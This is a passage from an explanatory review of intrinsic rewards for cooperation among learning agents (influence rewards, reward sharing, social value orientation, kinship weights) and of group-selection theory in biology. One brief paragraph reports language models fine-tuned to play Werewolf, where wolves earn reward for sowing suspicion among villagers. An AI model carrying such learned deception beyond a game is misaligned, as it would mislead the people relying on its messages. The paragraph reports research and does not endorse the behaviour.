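Agents in the message version also learned to signal. Their symbols corresponded more consistently to their own actions with the influence reward than without it. An agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, and in those steps its symbol was closely related to a listener's next action. Without the influence reward, symbols were almost unrelated to listeners' actions.

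### Influence that harms

The influence formula doesn't take any agent's reward into account. In the earlier example, A earns 0.19 for moving, whether B finds an apple on the right or walks into a fining beam. A could also earn an influence reward by standing in B's way, since B would then have to turn around.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weight of the influence reward. Shah and colleagues likewise say that an agent earns the reward whether or not its influence benefits itself or its targets. Yet *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* lists the influence reward among the motivations that make selfish agents "care about one another". The reward depends on the agent's effect on what others do, and their welfare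 matters to the agent only if it affects how many apples the agent itself collects.

A test that seems to show concern for others has the same limitation. Jaques and colleagues shut one agent in a box and let a second agent either open it or eat from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box once their training had settled. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and their influence reward spiked when they did. The test confirms that the reward works as designed, but opening the box both changes the trapped agent's behaviour and helps it. An experimenter could separate influence from help by starting with both agents free and letting one shut the other in. Shutting the box would also change the other agent's behaviour sharply, so it would earn the influence reward too.

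The researchers argue that messages avoid the problem for two reasons. B can ignore a message, but not an agent that blocks its path. B's policy for moving also learns only from the game's reward, so B will learn to act on a message only if doing so increases its reward. A must therefore send B useful information to influence it.

To check this, they compared how much agents were influenced with how much those agents earned, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, but it would also appear if agents that had learned the game well were better at both using messages and finding apples.

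The researchers point out that the argument also depends on their agents meeting repeatedly. An agent that sends misleading symbols loses its influence because the others meet it again, but it might not in a single encounter.

Even if messages always help the listener, they may not help the group. In Harvest, a message that leads B to the last apple in a patch raises B's reward but lowers everyone else's. Jaques and colleagues found higher collective returns with messages, so this harm wasn't the main effect in their experiments, but their argument doesn't rule it out.

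Messages can also harm the listener when the players' interests conflict. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses an influence reward for language models that play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out hidden wolves. A villager earns the reward when others follow it in voting against a wolf, and a wolf earns it when villagers start to suspect each other. Villagers can't protect themselves by ignoring all messages, because they need the honest ones to find the wolves.

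### Tuning, discarded runs and attempts to repeat the results

Jaques and colleagues chose the settings for each version and game by random search and reported results from the best one, trained with five random seeds. The best settings had little in common. The weight on influence ranged from 0.146 to 4.825, and the measure of influence also varied. The basic version in Harvest, which scored 1,073, replaced the divergence with the term for the action B actually took. In the example, moving would then earn A 0.47 if B went right and −0.92 if B went left, which still averages 0.19.

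The researchers also searched the baselines' settings, but the influence agents had more settings to tune and so more chances of a lucky combination. To address this, they also plotted the average over each method's five best settings. The influence agents were still ahead, so a single lucky setting is unlikely to explain their advantage. These results don't show how well the reward would work in a new game without another search.

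They also discarded every Harvest run in which an agent had failed to learn to collect apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done. Such runs score very well because one fewer agent is eating, so the apples last longer. Excluding them is reasonable, since a group shouldn't get credit for cooperation when one member is merely incompetent, but it means the Harvest scores describe only the remaining runs. When the researchers multiplied collective return by equality, which lowers the score of a group with an idle member, the influence agents again came first.

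Independent tests have been less favourable, though none repeated the original training at full length. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) gave the learned-model version of the influence reward to all five agents in a group. In Cleanup, these agents did only marginally better than selfish ones, about as well as agents given a curiosity reward for reaching situations they had predicted badly, and worse than agents whose reward took the others' earnings into account. In Harvest, the influence reward made no substantial difference.

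Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps, compared with roughly 300 million in the original experiments, and used a different learning algorithm, PPO. Their results therefore can't refute the original ones, but they show that the reward doesn't produce cooperation quickly. Because the influence reward tied with curiosity, it may help early in training mainly by making agents try more things.

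The other evidence is even weaker. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined curiosity and empowerment rewards in the same two games and found no conclusive effect, but it used PPO without tuning its settings. Jaques helped write *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, public code for both games. The copy by timf34 includes results only for untuned PPO, with a note that A3C, the algorithm in the original experiments, "remains untested". *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares the published learning curves for Cleanup instead of running new experiments. Inequity-averse agents reached a return of about 250 after 160 million steps, while agents with the basic influence reward reached 200 after 300 million.

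Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, tested the reward outside social dilemmas, in two tasks where a pair of agents must work together to earn anything. When the agents had to push a heavy box to a wall, pairs with the influence reward scored 87 on average, and pairs with Fayad and Ibrahim's method scored 147. In a task with locked rooms, the success rates were 25% and 68%, respectively. These gaps may be overstated, because researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

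### Tying influence to a goal

Several later methods reward only some kinds of influence. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the agents' influence on the same key parts of the environment. In *PIMAEX* (2025), the influenced agent rewards its peers when they lead it to situations it has not seen before. An agent that merely gets in the way would get little reward, but leading a peer to a new situation doesn't necessarily benefit that peer.

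Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, address harmful influence most directly. They illustrate the problem with agents hunting prey together, where one has a strong effect on a teammate by forcing it off a good route. Their method uses a learned model of the environment to predict where the teammates would end up over several steps, both with the agent's actual action and with alternatives. It then multiplies the size of the difference by a gate:

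intrinsic reward = weight × gate × effect on teammates' future

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage, meaning how much better the step turned out for the team than expected:

advantage = team reward now + γ × expected future reward after the step − expected future reward before it

An action with a large effect thus earns little if the team's prospects get worse. Looking several steps ahead also lets an agent earn credit for delayed effects, which the original reward misses. Yu and colleagues report that their method improved on leading earlier methods by an average of 26.9% in a set of simple movement games and 10.1% in StarCraft battles.

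The gate is the same for every agent, so an agent that hinders a teammate can still earn the reward if the step goes well for some other reason. A bigger obstacle in Cleanup or Harvest is that the method assumes a single reward shared by the whole team. In a social dilemma each agent has its own reward, and someone would have to add these up to calculate the gate. The original influence reward was attractive because it didn't require combining rewards in this way.

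Shah and colleagues return to empowerment and let each agent maximise either its own or another agent's. When two mechanically linked agents each maximised their own, they cooperated if they were about equally strong, but otherwise one came to dominate. An agent that maximises another's empowerment tries to increase the other's control over its own future, which is a different aim from influencing it. Such an agent would have a reason to open the box for a trapped companion, but no reason to shut a free one in. More control over the future doesn't guarantee more apples, though, so the companion might still go hungry.

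## Rewards that count other agents' gains

The most direct way to make an agent's reward depend on how much its neighbours eat is to add their rewards to its own:

total reward = own reward + weight × sum of the others' rewards

When an agent's total reward includes other agents' rewards with a positive weight, another agent's loss always lowers that total, while it can raise the reward of an envious agent. Obstructing another agent earns nothing under this scheme, but it can earn the influence reward. The designer has to choose only the weight, but every agent must be able to observe the others' rewards.

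### One prosocial player in a Stag Hunt

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether it helps to give this reward to only one agent. In their Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together earn 2 each. A player who forages for mushrooms earns 1 whatever the other does, and a lone hunter gets hurt. When both hunt or both forage, neither player gains by switching alone, so the outcome depends on how they start and how they learn.

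Suppose a lone hunter loses 2, and a player thinks its partner will hunt with probability p. A selfish player does better by hunting if 2p − 2(1 − p) > 1, which means that p must exceed 0.75. A prosocial player maximises

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

With α = 0.5, an outcome in which only one player hunts is worth −0.5 to the prosocial player, whichever player that is. Hunting is then its better choice once p, the probability that its partner hunts, exceeds 0.375. The prosocial player therefore starts to hunt while still fairly doubtful that its partner will. The partner then meets a hunter more often and learns to hunt too, even if it is selfish.

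Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that a higher α for either player enlarges the set of starting points from which both end up hunting. One prosocial player is enough to guarantee joint hunting if its α exceeds a threshold. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1, because hunting alone hurts the hunter without helping a partner who forages. An α of 0.5 therefore makes joint hunting more likely but not certain. In their simulations with simple learners, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

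The result weakened in groups of five. When one central agent played with each of the other four, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with each other, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In another game, the payoff depended on the lowest effort anyone made, and groups coordinated badly even when all five agents were prosocial. Trying harder in this game helps nobody while another agent's effort stays low, so counting the others' rewards gives an agent no reason to raise its effort first.

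The game also has to let agents find the good outcome by chance. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a grid game that they also called Harvest, in which a young plant is worth 1 to whoever picks it and a ripe one is worth 2 to both players. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game, because once that agent waited for plants to ripen, its partner could easily learn to wait too. It made little difference in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest player. Early in training, that player usually runs into the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it.

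### Exploitation and unequal shares

The Stag Hunt favours prosocial rewards because both players prefer the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player with α = 0.5 cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner learns to defect and earns 4, while the prosocial player earns 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this risk and recommend keeping α at or below 0.5, so that an agent accepts a loss only if its partner gains at least as much.

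Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, tried to prevent exploitation by making the share of reward an agent gives each co-player depend on how friendly that co-player is. The agent estimates friendliness by comparing the reward it expects given the co-player's action with the average it would expect over the actions the co-player might have taken. The influence reward uses a similar comparison but measures a change in behaviour instead of expected reward. Gifts add to the recipient's own reward, so even a selfish recipient has a reason to stay friendly. Kong and colleagues report that the method improved cooperation without making the outcome less fair.

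Giving every agent the shared reward leaves no selfish agent to exploit the others, but it doesn't remove inequality. Jaques and colleagues trained groups in Cleanup and Harvest with the reward formula at the start of this section, as a comparison for their influence agents. They tried weights from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both games. The groups earned more in total than selfish ones, but some members earned far more than others. In every Cleanup group with a collective return above 20, at least one agent earned nothing or lost reward overall.

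The five-agent Cleanup example suggests why. E cleans and eats nothing, but the other four eat 0.5 apples per step in total, so E receives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. A eats 0.2 apples per step and receives 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.455. E's reward is only about 7% lower than A's, so E would have little reason to leave the river even if it could take A's place. With a weight of 1, the difference would disappear because every agent would receive the group's total.

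Shared rewards also make learning harder. Du and colleagues explain that when a whole team receives a single reward, an agent can't tell whose action earned it. Peysakhovich and Lerer expect an agent to learn more slowly when its actions affect the others only weakly, because the others' rewards then add mostly noise.

### Social value orientation

Social psychologists describe how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's with an angle, called social value orientation. Put an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the mean reward of the others on the vertical axis. The angle of the resulting point is

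angle = arctan(others' mean reward / own reward)

With the smoothed rewards from the Cleanup example, this gives:

| Agent | Own smoothed reward | Others' mean | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 3 | 21° |
| B, C, D | 4 | 4 | 45° |
| E | 0 | 5 | 90° |

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists cut-offs that psychologists use for people. A person above 57.15° counts as altruistic, from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and below that as competitive. By these cut-offs, A would be individualistic, B, C and D prosocial, and E altruistic. But the angles are calculated from the smoothed rewards, so they reflect only what each agent received, not whether it cleaned.

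There are two ways to turn an orientation into a reward. One treats the angle as a pair of weights:

reward = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × others' mean reward

Social value orientation expresses weighted reward sharing as an angle. At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 45° its own and the others' reward count equally, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. For example, Jaques and colleagues' weight of 0.85 on the sum of four agents' rewards is a weight of 3.4 on their mean, which corresponds to an angle of about 74°. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies orientation weights to the costs in two-player games, and *Role Play* (2024) uses orientation similarly to give learning agents different roles.

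McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treat the orientation as a target instead. An agent observes the angle that the group's smoothed rewards form and pays a penalty for missing its target:

total reward = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

This seemingly small change gives agents different incentives. The angle depends only on the ratio between the two rewards, so it stays the same if everyone earns a tenth as much. An agent can also reach a high target by lowering its own reward. Suppose A has a target of 90°, the most altruistic possible, and stops eating apples, and nobody picks up the ones it leaves. Its angle rises from 21° to 90° and its penalty disappears, even though no other agent has gained anything. The collective return falls from 500 to 300, and equality falls from 0.68 to 0.60.

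A weighted sum wouldn't reward A for this, because the others' mean stays at 3. An agent with a 90° target might also press the button proposed earlier for telling guilt from altruism, even though pressing it only destroys some of the agent's own surplus. Pressing benefits the agent as long as it values the lost surplus less than the reduction in its penalty.

The target also has an odd effect at the selfish end. Agent A misses a target of 0° by 21° because the others earn something, so its penalty would fall if they collected no apples. McKee and colleagues call such agents individualistic, but the formula, taken literally, makes them slightly spiteful. With cosine and sine weights, an agent at 0° ignores the others.

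### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues tested whether a population does better when its members have different orientations. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so each agent played with changing groups. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the patches are too far apart for one to revive another.

In each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four each with all targets at 0°, 45° or 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, with targets drawn from a bell curve around an average between 15° and 75°. The standard deviation was between 5.6° and 11.3°, so even the mixed populations were not very varied. The averages at the end of training were:

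| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
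| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

(The returns seem to cover all 30 agents, since only then do they fit the median returns in the same paper. On that reading, 1,939 is about 65 apples per agent per episode. The equality values for Cleanup populations that earned almost nothing mean little.)

In Cleanup, the mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it far more evenly. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the most, but their equality score was only 0.29, about what a population would score if 9 of its 30 agents split everything equally and the other 21 got nothing. Because a total doesn't show how returns are distributed, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, the median return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and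 4.2, respectively.

These results are weaker evidence for diversity than they appear. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, but no uniform population had a target of 75°, so the mixed populations differ from the uniform altruists in both average and spread. The two kinds share only one average, 45°. At that average, the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch, but the difference was within the variation between runs, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The comparison of medians has the same problem because it pools populations with different average targets.

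The mixed populations also differed in how widely their targets were spread, which allows a more direct test of whether diversity helps. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with slightly higher median returns when the average target was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, the association was not significant (p = 0.30). On this evidence, a high but not extreme target explains more of the success than diversity does. Training a uniform population at 75° would settle the question.

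### Why pure altruists split into givers and takers

The low equality among uniform altruists surprised McKee and colleagues. In both games, most agents did the work or held back, while a minority took the apples. Such a split is hard to avoid with a 90° target, because an agent meets it only if it earns nothing while the others earn something, and a whole group can't do that at once. Five agents can all reach a 45° target, however, by eating equal amounts.

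The shape of the penalty then pushes agents towards one role or the other. Take an agent with a 90° target whose neighbours have a mean smoothed reward of 5:

| Own smoothed reward | Angle | Distance from target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90° | 0° |
| 5 | 45° | 45° |
| 10 | 27° | 63° |
| 20 | 14° | 76° |

The agent's first five units of reward lower its angle by 45°, and the next five lower it by only 18°. Eating a little therefore incurs most of the possible penalty for few apples. As long as the others' earnings stay the same, the agent does best by eating either nothing or as much as it can. Since all the agents have the same target, the reward doesn't determine which of them take which role, and chance events early in training presumably do.

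McKee and colleagues connect the split with interdependence theory, an older idea from social psychology that distinguishes a game's payoffs from how each player values them. The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut observed in 1978 that, in many games, if one player acts for the other's benefit, the other does better by pursuing its own payoff than by being equally selfless. In Cleanup, for example, some agent has to eat the apples that another's cleaning allows to grow.

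With a 75° target, a giver like E, at 90°, overshoots by 15° and is penalized for eating nothing. It could reach 75° by raising its smoothed reward to about 1.3, which takes roughly one apple every 30 steps. Eating now both earns E reward and reduces its penalty, so eating nothing is no longer the best policy for a giver. This effect doesn't depend on diversity either.

A mixed population does have a basis for dividing the work. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game over 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleared more waste and more often went to the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread out the harvesting. In both games, agents still earned more relative to the others than their targets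 called for. Because the researchers picked these populations from among the high performers, the results don't show how often mixed populations succeeded.

A similar pattern appears without any reward term. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, language models played the board game Port of Mars after reading a description of social value orientation and their assigned angle. Players with higher (less selfish) angles spent more on the health of the shared system, and the more selfish players asked for more in trades than they offered.

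### Weights set by genetic similarity

All of these rewards treat an agent's neighbours alike, apart from the one that Kong and colleagues adapt to behaviour. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each neighbour a weight that depends on how closely related it is. Each agent has a genotype, which is simply a list of numbers, and the similarity h of two agents is the share of positions at which their lists match. Agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of 0.75. An agent's reward is then

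own payoff + sum of (h × payoff) over all other agents

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The weighted rewards are:

| Similarity | Own action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | defect | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | cooperate | 4.5 | 2.5 |
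| 0.5 | defect | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | cooperate | 5.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.75 | defect | 5 | 1.75 |

At a similarity of 0.75, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so there is no longer a dilemma. At 0.5, each player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. This is a game of Chicken, and in its stable outcomes one player cooperates while the other defects. With these payoffs, this happens for any similarity between 1/4 and 2/3. Moderate concern for others can therefore replace mutual defection with an outcome in which only one player makes a sacrifice.

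The middle range vanishes if cooperating always takes c from the actor and gives b to the partner. An agent then cooperates whenever h × b > c, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 simple learners, one for every possible genotype of six positions with two variants each. If b is twice c, for instance, an agent should cooperate with partners that match it in at least four positions. The agents could recognise each partner but not see its genotype. They learned to cooperate with partners above the predicted similarity and to defect against the rest. Without the weighted reward, they all defected.

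In another experiment, agents could not tell their partners apart and had to treat them all the same way. Each of eight communities had its own genotype, and its members had more links to each other than to outsiders. Agents cooperated more when fewer of their links led outside their community, and when the benefit of cooperating was larger relative to its cost. Some cooperation appeared even without the weighted reward.

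The agreement with Hamilton's rule is not very surprising, because the researchers wrote the similarity weight into the reward, which makes cooperation the better choice exactly when h × b exceeds c. The experiment confirms that the agents learn to make that choice. It can't show that evolution would produce such a reward, because the genotypes never change and only set the weights. The agents also choose between two ready-made actions and learn only from the immediate payoff, so they face none of the difficulties of Cleanup or Harvest. Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a game in which agents forage, fight and reproduce.

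Their weights do allow social structures that teams don't. An agent may share 60% of its genotype with each of two others that share only 20% with each other. It would have reason to help both, even though those two might fight each other over scarce food. But because the weights depend only on genetic similarity, an agent would keep helping a close relative that never helped in return.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

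In all this work, the designers know how much weight each agent gives to the others because they set it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from an agent's behaviour and try to work out the weight. They assume that each agent maximises

own reward + altruism level × mean of the others' rewards

An altruism level of 0 means the agent ignores the others, 1 means it counts their mean reward as much as its own, and a negative level means it gains from their losses. The agent's own reward is also unknown and can include private tastes, so an observer who watches E clean the river can't tell whether E wants the others to have apples or just likes cleaning.

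Villin and Dimitrakakis show that watching the same agents in different groups can resolve this. An agent's taste for cleaning stays the same in every group, but an altruist's behaviour depends on what its companions want. If E cleans among agents that like apples and stops among agents that don't care about them, a liking for cleaning can't explain the difference. They prove that observing each agent in two groups is enough to determine its altruism level exactly, and its own reward up to a constant, provided the companions behave differently enough. At best, three groups are enough to observe every agent twice. The proof assumes that the agents know each other's rewards, are equally altruistic towards all their companions and act almost optimally.

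For practical use, Villin and Dimitrakakis propose a two-step statistical method. It estimates which policies could have produced the observed behaviour, then searches for the rewards and altruism levels under which those policies are close to the best response to the other agents. They tested it on randomly generated three-player games, using a scale on which random guessing has an error of 1. The error for altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with only one. Two existing methods, which used one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. Varying the groups doesn't always make such a large difference. Another of their methods had an error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with several, although it was less reliable in their four-player games.

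They also tried the method in a simulated kitchen, where three slightly antisocial chefs work in pairs. One chef is rewarded for delivering meals, another for cooking them, and the third for both. After inferring these rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an artificial partner and varied its altruism level. With their method, raising the level helped the remaining chef almost as much as it would have if the partner had known the true rewards. With an existing method called MAMQL, raising it did not help the chef and sometimes hurt it, because the partner acted on a wrong estimate of the chef's reward.

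Giving others' rewards a large weight doesn't help if the agent is wrong about what those rewards are. This problem doesn't arise in Cleanup and Harvest, because every agent wants apples and the researchers give the learning algorithm the exact rewards. The kitchen was also an easy test in one respect, because the simulated chefs followed the same model of altruism that the method assumes, and people may not.

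## When selection between groups favours altruism

Designers wrote all of these rewards by hand. Wang and colleagues instead evolved the reward by selecting on group success. Their approach draws on group selection, an old idea that biologists have disputed since the 1960s.

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers an individual's own fitness (the number of offspring it leaves) and raises the fitness of others, so even a bacterium can be an altruist. The puzzle is why selection doesn't remove such behaviour, since selfish neighbours benefit from it and leave more offspring than altruists do.

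### How altruists lose in every group and still spread

Suppose there are two groups of ten. Group 1 has eight altruists and Group 2 has two. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10. Each altruist gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 5 units, which are shared equally among all ten members of its group, itself included. The altruist gets back only 0.5, so it would be better off giving nothing. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

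| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruists at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Fitness of an altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Fitness of a selfish member | 14 | 11 | 11.6 on average |
| Altruists among the offspring | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

Altruists do worse than selfish members in both groups, so their share falls within each group. Their overall share still rises, because most altruists live in Group 1, which leaves more offspring. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and Khan makes the same connection in *Cooperation and multilevel selection*.

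If the groups stay apart and keep growing under the same rules, the altruists' overall share rises to about 59% after eight generations and then declines. By then most individuals belong to Group 1, where the altruists' share is still falling. For altruism to keep spreading, the population has to keep forming new groups that differ from each other.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to separate the two effects in the early 1970s. For groups of equal size, his equation can be written as

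average fitness × change in overall share = Cov(group fitness, group share) + average of (group fitness × change in group share)

Here "share" is the proportion of altruists, and a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. The covariance (Cov), which is the between-group term, is positive if groups with a larger share of altruists leave more offspring per member. The remaining, within-group term is negative if the share of altruists falls within groups.

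In the example, the groups' average fitnesses are 13.2 and 10.8. The between-group term is 0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16, so their sum is 0.20. Dividing that by the overall average fitness of 12 gives a rise of 1.7 percentage points, as in the table.

With an altruist's cost written as c and the benefit it adds as b, the two terms become

- between groups: (b − c) × variance of the groups' shares
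- within groups: −c × average of p(1 − p), where p is a group's share

The first term grows as the groups differ more from one another. The second is zero if every group contains only one type, because altruists then have no selfish groupmates to take advantage of them.

A small change in group membership can change which of the two terms is larger. If one altruist from Group 1 swaps places with a selfish member of Group 2, the groups have seven and three altruists. The between-group term drops to 0.16 and the within-group term becomes −0.21, so the overall share of altruists now falls from 50% to 49.6%.

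### Hamilton's rule and assortment

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had approached the problem from the individual's side in 1964. By Hamilton's rule, which Rosseau and colleagues built into their agents' rewards, selection favours an altruistic act if r × b > c, where r is the actor's relatedness to the recipients, b is their benefit and c is the actor's loss. J. B. S. Haldane had expressed the same idea when he offered to give up his life for two siblings or eight first cousins. Siblings share half their genes on average, and first cousins an eighth. Sinervo (1997) points out in *Levels of Selection* that saving two siblings gives no net gain, since −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, so selection would favour the sacrifice only if it also saved a cousin.

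Relatedness in this rule measures how much more likely an altruist is than a selfish individual to have altruists around it, whether or not they are family. In the example, a randomly chosen member of an altruist's group is an altruist with probability 0.68, counting the altruist itself because it shares in its own gift. For a selfish individual, the probability is 0.32. Relatedness is the difference, 0.36, so r × b is 1.8. This is how much more an altruist receives on average than a selfish individual does, and it exceeds the cost of 1.

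The tendency of altruists to be grouped together is called assortment. Random grouping doesn't provide enough of it. If groups of ten form at random from a large population, an altruist's companions are no more likely to be altruists than anyone else's. The only relatedness comes from the share of its own contribution that an altruist gets back, so r is 0.1 and r × b is 0.5. Altruism then declines, even though every altruist adds five times what it gives up.

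The simplest way to produce assortment is for relatives to found a group together, because an altruist's siblings have probably inherited the same genes. Low migration also helps, since it lets differences between groups build up. However, individuals that stay where they were born compete with their relatives for food and space, which can cancel the benefit of helping them.

Movement doesn't always mix altruists and selfish individuals evenly, though. In the simulations of *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, individuals followed simple local rules for moving together, and groups repeatedly merged and split. Cooperators still ended up together often enough for cooperation to evolve, even though individuals couldn't recognise cooperators.

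In principle, altruists could also recognise each other directly. Biologists call a gene a greenbeard if it gives its carriers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and makes them help anyone else who has the mark. Assortment is then perfect even among strangers. But a mutant that has the beard without the helpfulness receives help without giving any, so it outcompetes the carriers that do help.

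A group can also reduce the advantage that selfish members have inside it. Altruism was declining in the example of groups with seven and three altruists. If each group spreads half of every altruist's loss over all its members, the within-group term halves and the altruists' overall share rises to 50.5%. The groups differ as much as before and each altruist contributes as much, so the change comes only from the smaller advantage of being selfish.

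### The objections of Maynard Smith and Williams

The controversy began with the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who argued in the 1960s that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. In his view, groups that showed restraint would survive while others died out. Agents in Harvest face the same problem, except that they must limit how many apples they take rather than how many offspring they have.

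The best-known critics of group selection, George C. Williams and John Maynard Smith, objected mainly that a selfish individual in a restrained group leaves more offspring than its neighbours, so its descendants take over. Groups also die out and replace each other much more slowly than individuals do. Sinervo concludes that group selection is possible but needs very small groups and enormous differences in their success, which would be rare in nature.

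Lecture slides from the University of Utah add that groups usually differ from each other less than individuals do, and that migration makes groups more alike. Selection between groups therefore has less variation to act on, as well as less time.

Maynard Smith made the argument more precise in 1964 with an imaginary population of mice. A single fertilised female founds a colony in each haystack, her descendants breed there for a few generations, and then all the mice leave, mix and found new colonies. He assumed that selfish mice completely replace altruists in any haystack that contains both. Altruism therefore survives only in haystacks with no selfish mice, and even a little migration threatens it. But this assumption makes the loss within groups as large as possible. Altruists can persist more easily if they only decline in mixed haystacks rather than disappear.

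In a 1966 book, Williams also asked what would count as evidence. A herd of fast deer may escape predators better than a herd of slow ones, but each deer is fast because speed helps that deer. Selection between individuals explains the herd's success without selection between herds. *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* turns his view into a general rule that adaptations at any level require selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine them.

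House mice provide a possible natural case. A male with one copy of the t-allele, a gene variant, passes it on in 85–95% of his sperm instead of half. A male with two copies is sterile. Sinervo reports that the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated an expected frequency of 0.70 for the t-allele but found only 0.36. House mice live in small groups, usually with two breeding males. If both are sterile, the group dies out and its t-alleles are lost. This could explain the gap, but a mismatch with a model is only indirect evidence that groups die out. The example also doesn't involve altruism, since selection between groups would be holding back a gene variant that spreads at the expense of the alternative variant in the same animal.

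### A condition for groups that split

The critics' objections are about the size of the two effects, so it is useful to know how large a benefit altruism needs. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, worked this out for a simple model. Cooperators pay c to give another member of their group b, and individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Offspring stay in their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size n may split in two, and another group then disappears, so the number of groups remains at m. Selection favours cooperation if

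b/c > 1 + n/m

With 10 groups of at most 10 members, selection favours altruism if the benefit is more than twice the cost. This threshold falls to 1.1 times the cost with 100 such groups, and rises to 11 times with 10 groups of at most 100 members. A lone cooperator is at a disadvantage within its group, and its descendants are less likely to take over by luck when the group is larger. If they do take over, the group grows faster and splits more often.

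Selection "favours" altruism here if a single cooperator in a population of defectors is more likely to take over the whole population than a mutant whose behaviour makes no difference, though the cooperator's chance may still be tiny.

The formula also assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, that there are many large groups, and that groups rarely split. Rare splits give each group time to become all cooperators or all defectors. Nearly all the variation is then between groups, which the Price equation requires for a large between-group term. The basic model also has no migration, and adding it raises the benefit needed for selection to favour cooperation.

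### Multilevel selection and kin selection

Later supporters of group selection gave up the claim that animals generally act for the good of the group. They speak of multilevel selection, in which selection acts on individuals and groups at the same time and either may be stronger. They also define groups more loosely. In David Sloan Wilson's "trait groups", introduced in 1975, individuals only have to affect each other's fitness, however briefly they are together.

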